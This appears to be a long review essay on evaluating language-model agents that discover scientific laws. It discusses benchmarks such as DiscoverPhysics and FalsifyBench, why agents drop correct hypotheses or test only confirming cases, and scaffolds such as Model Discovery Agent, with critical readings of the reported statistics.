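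Dürr could judge the agent's models on synthetic data, where the true form was known. In one dataset, 15 groups followed lines with different slopes. The agent let the slopes vary in its first revision, which produced most of the possible improvement, but it later added a bend that the true model did not have. The held-out score improved with both changes.

This agent had more help than the agents in three_species. Its data included each observation's group, statisticians have long modelled football this way, and its general instructions mentioned a technique used mainly with hierarchical models. The study therefore shows that an agent can allow for labelled groups, but not that it would discover unlabelled ones.

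### How designers decide who may differ

A single run may not be typical of how a model treats groups. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) collected about 5,000 analyses of three real datasets from four models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5. The analyses differed in how they modelled variation between programmers, whether they allowed for correlated errors within groups, and how they pooled survey years. On a US election survey, even analyses that passed an automated audit differed on the direction of the effect. Some prompts urged the agents to find support for the hypothesis, which added to the spread. Bertran and colleagues do not count how many analyses ignored a grouping, so their study does not show how often agents make the error made in three_species.

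In other work on real subjects, the designers decide in advance whether everyone shares one form. Kwon, Seo and Lee (2026), in *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models*, search for one program that describes everyone's choices in a task, refit its parameters for each person, and prune parameters that hardly vary between people. *Think-Aloud Reshapes Automated Cognitive Model Discovery Beyond Behavior* (2026) describes a separate search for each of 72 participants, so the form itself can differ from person to person.

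Allowing for differences between subjects can also lead to overfitting when each subject supplies little data. Yang, Karakioulaki and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Guided ODE Discovery and Parameter Inference from Small-Cohort Aggregate Data*, modelled 46 patients with a rare skin disease. Their system describes each parameter by a distribution across patients. A rival method fitted separate parameters to each patient and had a lower error, 0.53 against 0.64, but the researchers judged its equations implausible. The patients had five observations each on average, and 16 had only two. Both figures are training errors, so the rival's lower error may only reflect overfitting. The researchers relied instead on medical knowledge and on a model that experts had developed independently.

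### Structure that nobody designed

In a simulated world, an agent's proposed structure can be checked against the true one, but the world contains only what its author put in. Real data may contain kinds, causes and changes that no benchmark author has thought of, though there is no answer key to confirm that an agent has found one.

SciLaws-Parallel combines the two by taking its noise from real data. Huang and colleagues fit the hidden law to the measurements, subtract any smooth trend from the residuals to keep the law exactly true, and add randomly chosen residuals to the simulator's output. The trend is what the law systematically fails to explain, so subtracting it removes the evidence that could have led an agent to a missing term. Choosing residuals at random also breaks the link between each residual and the object it came from, which in the two-slope example was the only sign that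 there were two kinds of object.

An evaluator could instead plant a known difference between groups in a real dataset, then check whether an agent finds it. The rest of the dataset's structure would stay unchanged.

Testing a claim about structure that was already there usually requires a different kind of evidence. *Toward an automated science of the mind* (2026) points out that automated searches can produce distinct programs that predict the same behaviour, and suggests using recordings of brain activity to choose between them. Similarly, astronomers used telescopes to check whether the predicted planets Neptune and Vulcan existed.

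## Where the right hypothesis is lost

An agent can end with too simple a model because it never proposed the right class of hypothesis, proposed it but ran no experiment that could support it, or found support but dropped the class anyway. A longer list of candidate laws would help an agent that never thought of the right one, but not an agent that derived it and then dropped it. The submitted model can look the same in all three cases, so to tell them apart, researchers have to study the run itself, or change something about it and see whether the result changes.

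### Fifty failed runs, sorted twice

Wiemann and colleagues sorted the failures in DiscoverPhysics, the benchmark of simulated particles. On the 11 public worlds, 30 runs by Claude Opus 4.7 and 20 by GPT-5.5 exceeded the limit on prediction error, and the analysis covered all of them. Opus 4.7 read each transcript along with the true law, then summarised the submitted law and the mistakes behind it. In a second pass, it read the summary and gave the run two labels from lists that the researchers had written in advance. One label identified the missing ability that mattered most.

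| Main missing ability | Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Considering the right kind of law | 6 | 9 | 15 |
| Handling close approaches in the submitted code | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| Designing experiments that separate rival hypotheses | 8 | 1 | 9 |
| Writing code that matches the stated reasoning | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Telling a real effect from noise | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Acting on warnings from the fitting tool | 2 | 2 | 4 |
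| Knowing when to stop experimenting | 3 | 0 | 3 |

The other label named the stage at which the investigation went wrong.

| Stage of failure | Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never considered the right class of hypothesis | 3 | 5 | 8 |
| Never extracted the relevant signal from the data | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Saw the signal but drew the wrong inference | 10 | 5 | 15 |
| Met a contradiction and did not act on it | 8 | 2 | 10 |
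| Had the right idea but submitted the wrong code | 8 | 8 | 16 |

The main missing ability in 15 runs was considering the right kind of law, but Opus 4.7 placed only eight runs at the stage where the agent never considered the right class. The totals differ because an agent can see a telling pattern but misread it, and so never arrive at the right law. Its missing ability is then considering the right kind of law, but its failure belongs to the inference stage. One of Wiemann and colleagues' examples of this missing ability is the Opus 4.7 run on three_species, where the agent had clearly extracted a signal because it modelled a lopsided motion before dismissing it. At least seven of the 15 runs must have a different stage label, though the published totals do not show which.

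Eight is therefore the better count of runs in which the right class never came up. The 15 also include runs that made partial progress.

About a third of the failures had little to do with the class of hypothesis. In a world with an ordinary inverse-square force, four of GPT-5.5's five runs found the correct law but failed a test in which a probe passes straight through the source. One submitted program placed the particle at x = −252.

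Giving each run a single label also hides overlaps. The three_species world alone has examples for four of the seven abilities: the shared coupling, the missing close-range experiments, the stalled fits, and the separate couplings that two runs discarded. Any of these could have been the deciding mistake.

### How far to trust the labels

Opus 4.7 labelled both its own failures and those of a competitor, GPT-5.5. It attributed three of its own 30 failures, and five of GPT-5.5's 20, to never considering the right class of hypothesis. Wiemann and colleagues conclude that Opus 4.7 seems to have enough ideas and that its scientific discipline is the weaker element. They may be right, but chance could easily produce the difference between the two models, and they describe no human check of the labels.

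The failures also come from few worlds. Both models failed every run in four of the 11 worlds. If failing a run means failing the prediction test, those four worlds account for 40 of the 50 failures, including all 20 of GPT-5.5's. The analysis leaves out every run that predicted well with the wrong explanation, and those are the runs where a mistaken class of hypothesis is most likely to go unnoticed.

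In their main text, Wiemann and colleagues instead attribute the failures in the hardest worlds primarily to insufficient experimentation. The labels support this better for Opus 4.7 than for GPT-5.5. The main gap was poorly chosen experiments or stopping too soon for 11 of Opus 4.7's 30 failures, but for only one of GPT-5.5's 20.

The two explanations are hard to separate, because an agent may skip an experiment when it hasn't thought of the hypothesis the experiment would test. In other runs the problem was the experiment itself. In one, on the world called gravity, Opus 4.7 never varied a probe's inertia while holding everything else fixed. It concluded that inertia has no effect and left it out of the law, although dividing a force by inertia is a very familiar step in physics.

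A label is only a reader's judgement of a transcript. To show that a gap caused the failure, researchers have to intervene by supplying what was missing or removing a suspected obstacle, and then compare the results. Several studies have done this for proposing, testing and revising hypotheses, mostly in tasks much simpler than DiscoverPhysics.

### How many explanations a model proposes

*HypoSpace* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) measures how much of a set of valid explanations a language model can find. Its problems are small enough for a computer to list every explanation that fits. In one task, the model is given a top view of stacked blocks and proposes arrangements that match it. If three squares are occupied and each pile may be one to three blocks high, 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 arrangements fit the view. In the other tasks, the model proposes causal graphs that fit a set of interventions,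 or logical formulas that fit observed inheritance.

The benchmark reports three measures, and the model usually gets as many proposals as there are valid explanations:

- Validity is the share of proposals that fit the observations.
- Uniqueness is the share of proposals that do not repeat an earlier one.
- Recovery is the share of all valid explanations that the model found.

Suppose there are ten valid explanations and a model makes ten proposals. Eight proposals are valid, but three of those are repeats. The other two are invalid, and neither is a repeat. Validity is 80%, uniqueness is 70%, and recovery is 50%, because the model found five of the ten valid explanations.

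The strongest models recovered almost everything when the set was small and much less when it was large.

| Recovery | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block arrangements, 27 valid | 99% | 95% | 100% |
| Block arrangements, 125 valid | 75% | 65% | 79% |
| Causal graphs, hardest original setting | 99% | 99% | 100% |
| Causal graphs, 160 valid | 71% | 72% | 58% |

Validity stayed at 100% in both larger settings, so a test requiring only one valid answer would have shown no decline. Chen and colleagues call this mode collapse, meaning that the model keeps returning to the same few hypotheses. They attribute it to how the model's probability is distributed. If ten hypotheses hold 99% of the probability, 160 independent draws will produce fewer than 12 different hypotheses on average, even if all are valid.

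The figures in the table are much better than that. Drawing uniformly at random, with replacement, from 160 valid graphs would find about 63% of them in 160 draws, because 1 − (1 − 1/160)¹⁶⁰ ≈ 0.63. Two of the three models did better than this on causal graphs. The procedure showed each model its earlier proposals, so the models can fairly be criticized for often repeating them.

The results on logical formulas are stronger evidence of a narrow search. As the permitted formulas became more complex, GPT-5's recovery rate fell from 100% to 48% and GPT-4o's from 38% to 14%. Validity also fell, so repetition was only part of the problem. In another comparison, none of the seven models recovered any valid formula with more than three logical operators, although GPT-5 found 61% of the simpler ones.

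Chen and colleagues then asked the models for formulas of each exact level of complexity in turn. Grok 4 went from recovering none of the complex formulas to recovering 17%, and three other models went from none to 3%. The published percentages are consistent with 29 complex formulas, which would mean Grok 4 gained five formulas and the other three gained one each. Overall recovery rose for four models and fell for three, with DeepSeek-R1 dropping from 26% to 6%. Asking for complexity therefore helped only a little, so a habit of starting with simple forms can't be the whole explanation. Drawing three times as many proposals didn't reliably help either, changing recovery by about −1, +2 and −10 percentage points in the three models tested.

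HypoSpace measures the breadth of a model's hypotheses within a class it is given. Each task specifies that the answer is a causal graph, a pile of blocks or a formula built from certain operators. An agent in three_species had to go outside its initial class, but a model could score perfectly on HypoSpace without ever doing that.

### Familiar names and unfamiliar surroundings

An agent that proposes the right form may have worked it out from experiments or recognised it from the description. *PHYSGYM* (Chen, Piękos and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark designed to separate these two possibilities. It contains 97 physics problems, each available at four levels of prior knowledge. At the first level, the agent gets a full description of the system, so it could in principle derive the equation without experimenting. The second level removes the description, the third also removes the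 meanings of the variables, and the fourth replaces their names with labels such as var_1.

The equation is the same at every level, so a fall in success between levels would measure how much an agent relied on recognition. The problems also list quantities that have no effect on the outcome. No level hides a variable that affects the outcome, so PHYSGYM tests whether an agent can choose the right equation but not whether it can discover an unseen cause.

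*NewtonBench* tests each of its 108 altered laws in three settings: alone, inside a simple system, and inside a complex system, where the agent sees only quantities that depend on the law indirectly. The prompt supplies the system's other equations. The score depends only on whether the submitted equation has the right form, not on the values of its constants.

On the hardest group of laws, GPT-5 found the right form 83% of the time when the law stood alone, 65% in a simple system and 30% in a complex one. It could evidently propose most of these forms, but it failed more often when it had to infer the law's behaviour from indirect measurements. A low score in a complex system is therefore poor evidence that a model cannot propose the right form.

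### Settling early

NewtonBench also compares agents with and without a code interpreter. The interpreter helped weaker models, which no longer had to do the arithmetic themselves, but made stronger ones worse. The researchers attribute the harm to agents moving too early from exploring possible laws to using the tool to refine a mediocre one.

The comparison directly varied access to code, so it is good evidence that access changed those models' results. The explanation for the change is an interpretation of their behaviour. Wiemann and colleagues suspect that GPT-5.5 also settles early in the same way.

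An agent that settles early can still be right. In *When Agents Commit Too Soon*, Mehta and Datta (2026) ran an older model, Llama 3.1 70B, ten times on each of 100 questions that required searching for evidence. When the model's internal activity at the fourth step was more similar across runs of a question, those runs varied less in length. But the activity was about as similar on questions the model consistently got wrong as on those it got right. Much of the similarity arose because the runs had retrieved the same evidence.

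Mehta and Datta then told the model to commit to a strategy. Its runs varied 28% less than with a neutral instruction of the same length, but accuracy was about 90% with both. Getting the same form of law from repeated investigations is therefore weak evidence that the form is right. This applies to three_species, where all ten runs agreed on a shared coupling.

### Tests that can only agree

An agent gains little from proposing the right class of hypothesis if it never tests cases that its favourite hypothesis rules out. The psychologist Peter Wason studied this problem in 1960 with a game that Jhaveri and colleagues later adapted for language models. Wason told participants that 2, 4, 6 fit a hidden rule, which was any three increasing numbers. Participants proposed other triples, learned whether each one fitted, and announced the rule when they felt ready.

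Many people first guess a narrower rule, such as even numbers that rise by two. If they try 8, 10, 12, the answer is yes. This is a positive test, because it tries a case that the current hypothesis predicts will fit the rule. Every positive test of this hypothesis will get a yes, because every triple that fits the hypothesis also fits the true rule. Trying 1, 2, 3 would expose the mistake, because that triple gets a yes even though it doesn't fit the hypothesis.

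Only six of Wason's 29 participants got the rule right on their first announcement. Those six had made 1.79 tests that contradicted their own hypothesis for every test that fitted it, compared with 0.24 for participants whose first announcement was wrong.

### When a positive test can refute a hypothesis

The value of positive testing depends on how the hypothesis relates to the truth, as Joshua Klayman and Young-Won Ha pointed out in 1987. *FALSIFYBENCH* (Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi, 2026) sets out the possible relationships. The examples below all use Wason's rule, which is any three increasing numbers.

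| Hypothesis | Relation to the true rule | Test that refutes it |
|---|---|---|
| Even numbers rising by two | Too narrow | Negative: 1, 2, 3 gets a yes |
| Three different numbers | Too broad | Positive: 6, 4, 2 gets a no |
| Three even numbers | Partly overlapping | Positive: 6, 4, 2 gets a no. Negative: 1, 2, 3 gets a yes |

Someone who believes that any three different numbers fit the rule can refute that belief only with a positive test, meaning a triple of different numbers. A triple with a repeated number, such as 5, 5, 5, gets a "no", as the hypothesis predicts.

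By the same reasoning, an agent should test differently in the two DiscoverPhysics worlds with hidden structure among their sources. In three_species, the hypothesis that every fixed particle attracts probes is too broad, so a positive test can refute it if the agent runs it beside a repelling particle. In dark_matter, the hypothesis that only the visible particles exert a force is too narrow, so the agent needs a negative test in a patch with no visible particles.

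Advising an agent to seek disconfirmation would therefore not be enough. The agent also needs to run its positive tests in varied places, at varied times and on individual objects.

### Instructions that changed how models test

Jhaveri and colleagues gave language models a version of Wason's game with more varied rules. Each starting triple fitted four rules, including the hidden one. The model alternated between guessing the rule and testing a triple, for up to 45 turns. Each model played 80 games, and one correct guess at any point in a game counted as success.

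The study covered 11 model configurations, six of which reasoned at length before replying. Without special instructions, success rates ranged from 6% for the smallest model to 73% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Every configuration ran more positive tests than negative ones, and those that ran a higher share of negative tests tended to succeed more often.

That correlation alone does not establish a cause, so Jhaveri and colleagues changed the instructions. One version told the model to reverse some property of its previous test, as in their blicket experiment. Another asked it to find two rules, called DAX and MED, where MED covers everything that DAX excludes. A triple outside the original rule then counts as an example of MED instead of a failure. The averages below are calculated from their results for each model.

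| Average success | Ordinary instructions | Reverse a property | Find two rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six configurations with extended reasoning | 42% | 55% | 57% |
| Five configurations without it | 19% | 25% | 13% |

The instructions clearly helped the models that reasoned at length, but some results don't fit the explanation that they worked only by reducing positive tests. QwQ-32B, told to reverse a property, improved from 50% to 59% while its balance of positive and negative tests hardly changed. Turning on extended reasoning in the three Qwen3 models raised their success but made their tests more one-sided. In the largest, success rose from 33% to 41% while negative tests per positive test fell from 0.50 to 0.14. More careful reasoning about each result can evidently compensate, at least partly, for one-sided testing.

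Jhaveri and colleagues also trained two Qwen3 models on tests the models had produced when told to reverse a property. Without that instruction, the models did better than they had before training, including in the blicket task, which was not part of their training. In that task, they still did worse than untrained models given the instruction.

### Animals, vertebrates and spelling

FalsifyBench replaces the numbers in the 2-4-6 task with words, partly because language models have probably read about the original. A player might see "pocketed bat", "skimmer" and "tarsius glis", all of them vertebrates, when the hidden rule is "animals". The player's first guess is therefore usually too narrow, and only a negative test can refute it. In each of 100 games, the player had 20 turns to test triples or submit a guess. A separate copy of the same model judged whether the words fitted the rule.

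The best of 12 models, GPT-5.2-Chat, found the rule in 75% of games, while the best model without extended reasoning found it in 41%. Positive tests made up 27% of GPT-5.2-Chat's tests, compared with 66% to 82% for models without extended reasoning. In a statistical model of all 1,200 games, a player whose positive tests fell from 80% to 30% of the total would have about eight times the odds of success. Errors by the judging copy made little difference.

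Bertolazzi and colleagues call negative testing the primary driver of success, but they observed the models' strategies without changing them. The association may partly reflect capability, since a more capable model may both choose better tests and interpret the answers better. A model that refutes its guess also still has to think of a better one. GPT-OSS-20B made the smallest share of positive tests and refuted its own hypotheses most often, yet it was not among the two most successful models.

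The failed games suggest that this was often the difficulty. Players spent more turns in these games on hypotheses that only partly overlapped with the rule. GPT-5.2-Chat proposed a rule about spelling at some point in 92% of its failed games, such as that every word starts with the same letter, which is the wrong class of hypothesis when the true rule concerns meaning. It is unclear whether such guesses caused the failures or resulted from them. Failed games last longer, so they give more opportunity for a guess about spelling, and a player may have made one only after running out of better ideas.

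### Evidence that agents collect and leave unused

In several DiscoverPhysics runs, the agent met contrary evidence and kept its model, as when Opus 4.7 attributed an unexplained pull in dark_matter to noise. Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026), in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, looked for this behaviour on a much larger scale, in over 25,000 runs across eight areas of science. The tasks ranged from running a molecular simulation to identifying unknown ions in a solution. The agents used GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B, all of which newer models have overtaken.

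The most quoted findings come from 626 of these runs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 marked each hypothesis, test, piece of evidence and judgement in the transcripts and linked them. In 68% of the runs, the agent collected some evidence it never used. In 26%, it revised a belief because evidence refuted it. The rates vary widely between models.

| Share of runs showing the pattern | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-4o | GPT-OSS-120B |
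|---|---|---|---|
| Some evidence never used | 81% | 77% | 35% |
| Belief revised after a refutation | 41% | 21% | 13% |
| Contradiction left unresolved | 23% | 24% | 8% |
| Some hypothesis never tested | 48% | 44% | 72% |

The 68% figure is easy to overinterpret because one unused reading is enough to count, which makes an agent that takes more measurements more likely to qualify. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which performed best of the three and tended to use its tools most, had the highest rate. The rate was also higher in routine workflows (82%) than in tasks that required forming hypotheses (60%).

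The labelling method may inflate the figure further, because evidence counts as unused when the labeller draws no link from it, and the labeller was told to leave out any link it was unsure of. Experts reviewed the labels on 25 runs and agreed with 95.7% of them, but this review mostly checked the links the labeller drew, not the ones it omitted.

A low revision rate is also ambiguous, because an agent whose first hypothesis is right has nothing to revise. Unresolved contradictions are closer to what happened in dark_matter, and they appeared in about a quarter of the runs by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o. Frequent revision doesn't guarantee progress either, because the UNSATZ agents' revisions lowered training error but made predictions worse.

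Ríos-García and colleagues did intervene, by starting new runs partway through earlier ones, so that the agent inherited the earlier run's actions, results and reasoning. In routine workflows, inheriting one or two steps from a successful run was enough to raise the success rate above its usual level. In identifying ions, working out molecular structures and planning chemical syntheses, only a nearly complete successful run helped. Agents evidently failed at these tasks for some reason other than a poor start, but that reason is harder to infer from this result, since a nearly complete run may contain most of the answer.

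They also conclude that improving the scaffold can't repair these failures, because the choice of scaffold explained only 1.5% of the variation in success that their statistical model captured, compared with 41.4% for the language models' reasoning ability. But they compared just two general-purpose scaffolds, which differed mainly in how the agent wrote down its actions. The finding does not extend to scaffolds designed to make an agent consider rival hypotheses. One such scaffold, EvoSCM, greatly improved GPT-5.5's results on DiscoverPhysics.

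### Evidence withdrawn and reversed

A transcript can show that an agent mentioned a result, but not whether the result affected its conclusion. Zhang and Li (2026), in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, tested this by altering the data behind 18 multiple-choice questions about single-cell datasets, such as which gene identifies a certain cell type. For each question, one altered version removed the evidence for the correct answer and another made the evidence favour a different option. A statistic chosen in advance confirmed that each change had worked. Zhang and Li then ran agents based on Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and two GPT-5.6 models on every version.

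The Claude agents answered 95% of the questions correctly with the original data and 83% with no data. After Zhang and Li removed the evidence, the agents still earned 77% of the benchmark's credit. They reported in only 35% of these runs that the data were insufficient to answer the question, and even then they usually gave the original answer. In one run, an agent noticed that the gene PECAM1 was missing from the dataset and chose PECAM1 anyway as "the only option left".

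The multiple-choice format explains some of this, because an agent can reach the original answer by ruling out the others. When Zhang and Li added an option for insufficient data, agents running in Claude Code earned less than half as much credit for the original answer. Reversing the evidence is a better test because the data then support a specific alternative. The Claude agents chose that alternative in 61% of runs and kept the original answer in 30%.

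A biologist might also distrust a dataset that contradicts well-established knowledge. But most of the runs that kept the original answer contain no mention of a conflict. To test whether prior knowledge was responsible, Zhang and Li replaced every gene name with a meaningless code in ten of the tasks, much as PHYSGYM does with physical variables.

| Claude agents, ten gene tasks | Names shown | Names hidden |
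|---|---|---|
| Correct without data | 87% | 27% |
| Answer follows reversed evidence | 58% | 93% |
| Correct, and responsive to both changes | 39% | 69% |

With the original data, hiding the gene names barely changed accuracy, which shows that the agents could analyse the evidence. They followed it far more often once they could no longer recognise the genes. This is the clearest experimental evidence that a model's prior knowledge can override its measurements. Hiding the names also removes other clues about meaning, so Zhang and Li treat competition from prior knowledge as an important explanation, but not one proven to be the only cause.

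Their questions require choosing one option from a short list, not proposing the form of a model. It is unclear whether Newton's law of gravity competes with the evidence in three_species in the same way. An evaluator could test this by presenting the same simulation without mentioning physics, particles or forces.

### Interventions still to run in DiscoverPhysics

The experiments on instructions, code tools and gene names changed one condition and measured the effect. For agents that build models of physical systems, the best interventions so far are in UNSATZ, where Ji and colleagues swapped data between agents and recorded the hidden variables. In most cases, neither change was enough. By contrast, the claims that DiscoverPhysics agents never considered a class of hypothesis, mistook a signal for noise or stopped too soon are based on labels applied to transcripts.

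Three changes to three_species would turn those labels into testable claims:

- The evaluators could add to the prompt that the particles may differ in ways the data do not record. If agents then succeeded, thinking of the class was the obstacle. LongChang's guided condition came close to this, but it also gave agents a clue.
- They could keep the original prompt and add measurements taken beside individual particles. Success would point to the choice of experiments.
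- They could restart the two runs that derived separate couplings from just before the agents discarded them, and require a prediction test on new close-range experiments. If the agents then kept the couplings, a routine check would have saved a hypothesis that they had already found.

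## Agents built to widen their own set of models

Several scaffolds aim to stop an agent from settling on too small a set of models. Some prompt the agent for new forms of model when its existing ones predict badly, which can add a class of hypothesis it lacked. Others improve how the agent chooses experiments or records its reasoning, which may only help it search among the classes it already has.

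Model Discovery Agent, which Murphy describes, belongs to the first type. The language model only writes new model structures. Ordinary numerical code fits their parameters, assigns their probabilities, chooses the experiments and determines when the current models are inadequate.

### One cycle of Model Discovery Agent

In the chemistry tests, the agent has to find how the rate of an enzyme reaction depends on seven inputs, including concentrations, temperature and acidity. It starts with three measurements and a pool of nine textbook rate laws, plus up to 12 more from the language model GPT-5.6-Luna. A simplified cycle runs as follows:

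1. The program fits every law in the pool to the data by least squares.
2. It gives each law a score, BIC = N ln(RSS/N) + C ln N, where N is the number of measurements, RSS is the sum of squared residuals and C is the number of fitted parameters. A law's probability is proportional to e^(−BIC/2), so a poor fit and extra parameters both count against it.
3. It looks for the experiment on which the laws disagree most. For input settings a, the disagreement is V(a) = Σ pₘ(μₘ(a) − μ̄(a))², where pₘ is the probability of law m, μₘ(a) is its prediction and μ̄(a) is the weighted average prediction. The program measures the rate where V is largest.
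4. It checks the errors of the most probable law. If the median relative error is above a threshold, it asks the language model for six new laws. The prompt lists the laws already tried, their errors, and the inputs that correlate most with the best law's residuals. It asks for a different algebraic form, not an ad hoc correction.
5. It fits the new laws and keeps at most the 24 most probable. If one law has over 90% of the probability and a median relative error of at most 5%, it keeps only six.

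In one run, the pool grew from nine laws to 14 after six measurements. After eight measurements, the program assigned over 90% confidence to a single law, which met both conditions in the last step, so it cut the pool to six laws. By the fifteenth measurement, the fit was inadequate again, even with that law, and one of the language model's new proposals sharply reduced the error on held-out tests.

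### The gain from adding new laws

To measure the value of adding laws, Murphy ran the same agent with only the nine textbook laws. After 15 measurements, the agent that could add laws had a pass rate 33.3 percentage points higher. The whole gain came from the 48 reactions whose true laws were not among the nine, where the difference was 39.6 points. Both versions passed every run on the other nine reactions.

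This is good evidence that adding forms helped, and that the agent was not merely searching better among the old ones. The comparison does not show how much the check in step 4 contributed, because it combines the language model's initial proposals with its later ones. The missing laws were also fairly ordinary compound mechanisms, such as a textbook saturation law with an inhibitor and a temperature effect added, and the agent could set all seven inputs.

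Choosing experiments by disagreement also helped. In 12 of the reactions, the prediction error after 15 measurements was about 31% of the error with randomly chosen experiments.

Murphy also compared Model Discovery Agent with LLM-AutoSciLab, using the same language model for both. With 25 measurements, Model Discovery Agent passed 78.4% of 171 runs and LLM-AutoSciLab passed 15.8%. Model Discovery Agent had an advantage because it started with the nine textbook laws already written as programs. Murphy also had to repair the way LLM-AutoSciLab chose a final law. It had compared the training scores of some candidates with the validation scores of others, which gave an advantage to overfitted formulas that used all seven inputs. The repair reduced LLM-AutoSciLab's error at ten measurements by a factor of about nine.

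### Probabilities with no room for "none of these"

The probabilities in step 2 add up to 1 over the laws in the pool, so a law that nobody has proposed gets zero probability. Reserving some probability for unknown laws would be difficult, because an unspecified law makes no predictions to compare with the data.

In the two-slope example, suppose the pool contains y = bx, y = a + bx and y = bx + cx². The best fit of each is y = 2x, so all three have the same squared error. The first has one fewer parameter and gets 63% of the probability, while the others get 18% each. With a hundred times as many measurements of the same kind, the first law's share rises to 95%, even though all three laws are wrong.

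The check in step 4 would catch this problem, because the median relative error is 67%. But the correlations in the prompt would not help the language model find the answer. Half the residuals equal x and half equal −x, so their correlation with x is zero. The prompt would show that the fit is poor but not that the objects differ, unless the data recorded which object each measurement came from.

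In Murphy's tests on simulated diabetes patients, the simulator has 13 hidden variables but the agent's models are limited to six, so no model in the pool could match the simulator exactly. For one patient, a single model still held 99.81% of the probability after six experiments. Disagreement between models made up 38% of the variance of the glucose forecast after two experiments, but less than 0.001% after six. Murphy therefore treats the probabilities as approximate weights for prediction, not as calibrated chances that a mechanism is true.

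### A median can hide one informative failure

Using the median error in step 4 prevents a few outliers from triggering needless proposals, but Murphy acknowledges that it can also delay new proposals after a single informative failure.

In one dark_matter run, Opus 4.7 measured an acceleration 6.7 times too large, a relative error of 5.7/6.7, or 85%. If the agent had also taken 20 readings that its law predicted to within 5%, the median error would have stayed below 5%, and the check would not have triggered a new model. About half the readings would have to fail before the median moved much.

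The rule for choosing experiments could partly make up for this in three_species. Suppose the pool holds a 1/r law and a 1/r² law, both with one shared coupling, and that they agree at a distance of 50. At 0.5 from a single particle, the pulls they predict differ by a factor of 100. The program would therefore send a probe there, and if the particle repelled it, both laws would be contradicted. The first such failure would not raise the median above the threshold, but further close-range experiments could eventually do so.

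The rule would be less useful in dark_matter. Most laws built only from the visible particles predict a weak pull in an empty patch far from those particles. Their predictions differ little there, so the program would be unlikely to send a probe to that patch, even though it might contain a hidden source.

A second trigger could cover both cases. Whenever a single error is far above the known noise, the program could repeat the experiment from a slightly different starting point and request new models if the error persists. Murphy's experiments do not test this rule.

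### Adding variables that nobody measures

Model Discovery Agent can add hidden variables as well as new formulas. For each of 30 virtual diabetes patients, it chose meals and insulin doses and saw only noisy readings of glucose and insulin. It started with four models, each with three or four variables. In one run, the language model proposed a six-variable model after the third experiment, adding a delayed store of insulin and a lag in the glucose sensor.

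The simulator contains both kinds of delay, so the additions were sensible, although Murphy cautions that a variable's name doesn't establish its physiological meaning. One of the four starting models already included a sensor lag. The agent predicted glucose better than the rival methods, but the comparison does not separate the value of its new models from that of the four starting models.

Another test used six simulated neurons, each with one mechanism added to a standard model. The agent chose electrical pulses and saw 20 voltage readings per experiment. Its prompt included a warning that the current model might be incomplete and allowed two kinds of addition: an extra current through the cell membrane, or a slower shutdown of the sodium channels.

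The neuron example also shows how one wrong assumption about a model's form can lead to another. Ion channels open and close at random, which makes a neuron's voltage irregular. Murphy compared a model of a plain neuron with a model that had an extra current, using data from the second. When the neuron had fewer than about 1,000 channels of each type, a calculation that ignored this randomness favoured the plain model, while one that included it favoured the correct model at every noise level.

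### Testing where hypotheses disagree

LLM-AutoSciLab also keeps several hypotheses and runs experiments to distinguish between them. A small language model writes many candidates, and the program groups those with similar structures into families. Both steps continue until the mix of families stops changing. A larger language model then names a main hypothesis, some alternatives and the regions worth testing.

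While confidence in the leading law is low, the program measures where the candidates disagree most. Once confidence is high, it chooses experiments that refine that law. To guard against false confidence, it refits the law to random resamples of the data and lowers the confidence if the results vary. This check misses a wrong law that stays the same across resamples. In the two-slope example, resampling a large dataset would give a slope close to 2 every time.

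*LLM-AutoSciLab* reports the following results with GPT-4o-mini, a much older model than those in most of the other studies.

| Task | LLM-AutoSciLab | Best rival method |
|---|---|---|
| Altered physical laws (NewtonBench), correct form | 67.6% | 24.5% |
| Enzyme reactions, correct form | 35.1% | 31.6% |
| Gene networks, every link correct | 31.1% | 6.7% |

The enzyme results seem to be the most direct evidence that the system reaches new classes of hypothesis. It found the correct form for 43% of the hard reactions, which include mechanisms beyond the standard textbook set. The best competing method, Bayesian experimental design, found it for none of them. *LLM-AutoSciLab* attributes the difference to the language model's ability to propose mechanisms outside a fixed library.

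But the two methods do not seem to have been tested on the same reactions. The percentages for LLM-AutoSciLab fit 57 reactions, 21 of them hard, while those for Bayesian experimental design fit 38, only three of them hard. If so, LLM-AutoSciLab found 11 of 36 laws on the easy and medium reactions, and Bayesian experimental design found 12 of 35. LLM-AutoSciLab's entire lead would then come from the hard reactions, where it found nine of 21 laws and Bayesian experimental design found none of three, a gap that chance could easily produce.

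Tests that removed parts of the system provide better evidence. Performance fell substantially on all three benchmarks when hypotheses no longer guided the choice of experiments. On NewtonBench, removing the steps that diversify hypotheses and check their stability made the language model revert toward standard physics. The enzyme reactions don't test whether the agent would consider the possibility of an unmeasured input, because its list includes all seven inputs and it only has to find which ones matter.

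### A record of every change of belief

An agent that proposes the right class may still drop it without good reason, as two runs did in three_species. *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (Takahara and Mizoguchi, 2026) describes a scaffold, the Hypothesis Evolution Protocol, that makes such decisions visible. It stores each hypothesis with a probability and a permanent log. The agent can change the probability only by attaching evidence that passes a validation step. It can mark a hypothesis as supported only at 0.8 or above and as refuted only at 0.2 or below. It can also shelve a hypothesis, but must give a reason.

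Under these rules, the agents in three_species could not have refuted separate couplings without attaching evidence. They could still have shelved the idea as overfitting, but researchers would have found the decision and the reason for it in the log. The probabilities of the hypotheses also don't have to add up to a fixed total, so an agent can rate all of them as unlikely, which is impossible in Model Discovery Agent.

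Takahara and Mizoguchi tested the protocol on three open questions about which crystal structures a machine-learned model of atomic forces favors. An ordinary planning agent spent 83% of its classified steps on tests and none on explicitly revising its beliefs, while the agent with the protocol regularly revised its beliefs based on evidence. This is unsurprising because only the second agent had tools for recording beliefs. The comparison used three runs per agent and does not show which agent reached better conclusions.

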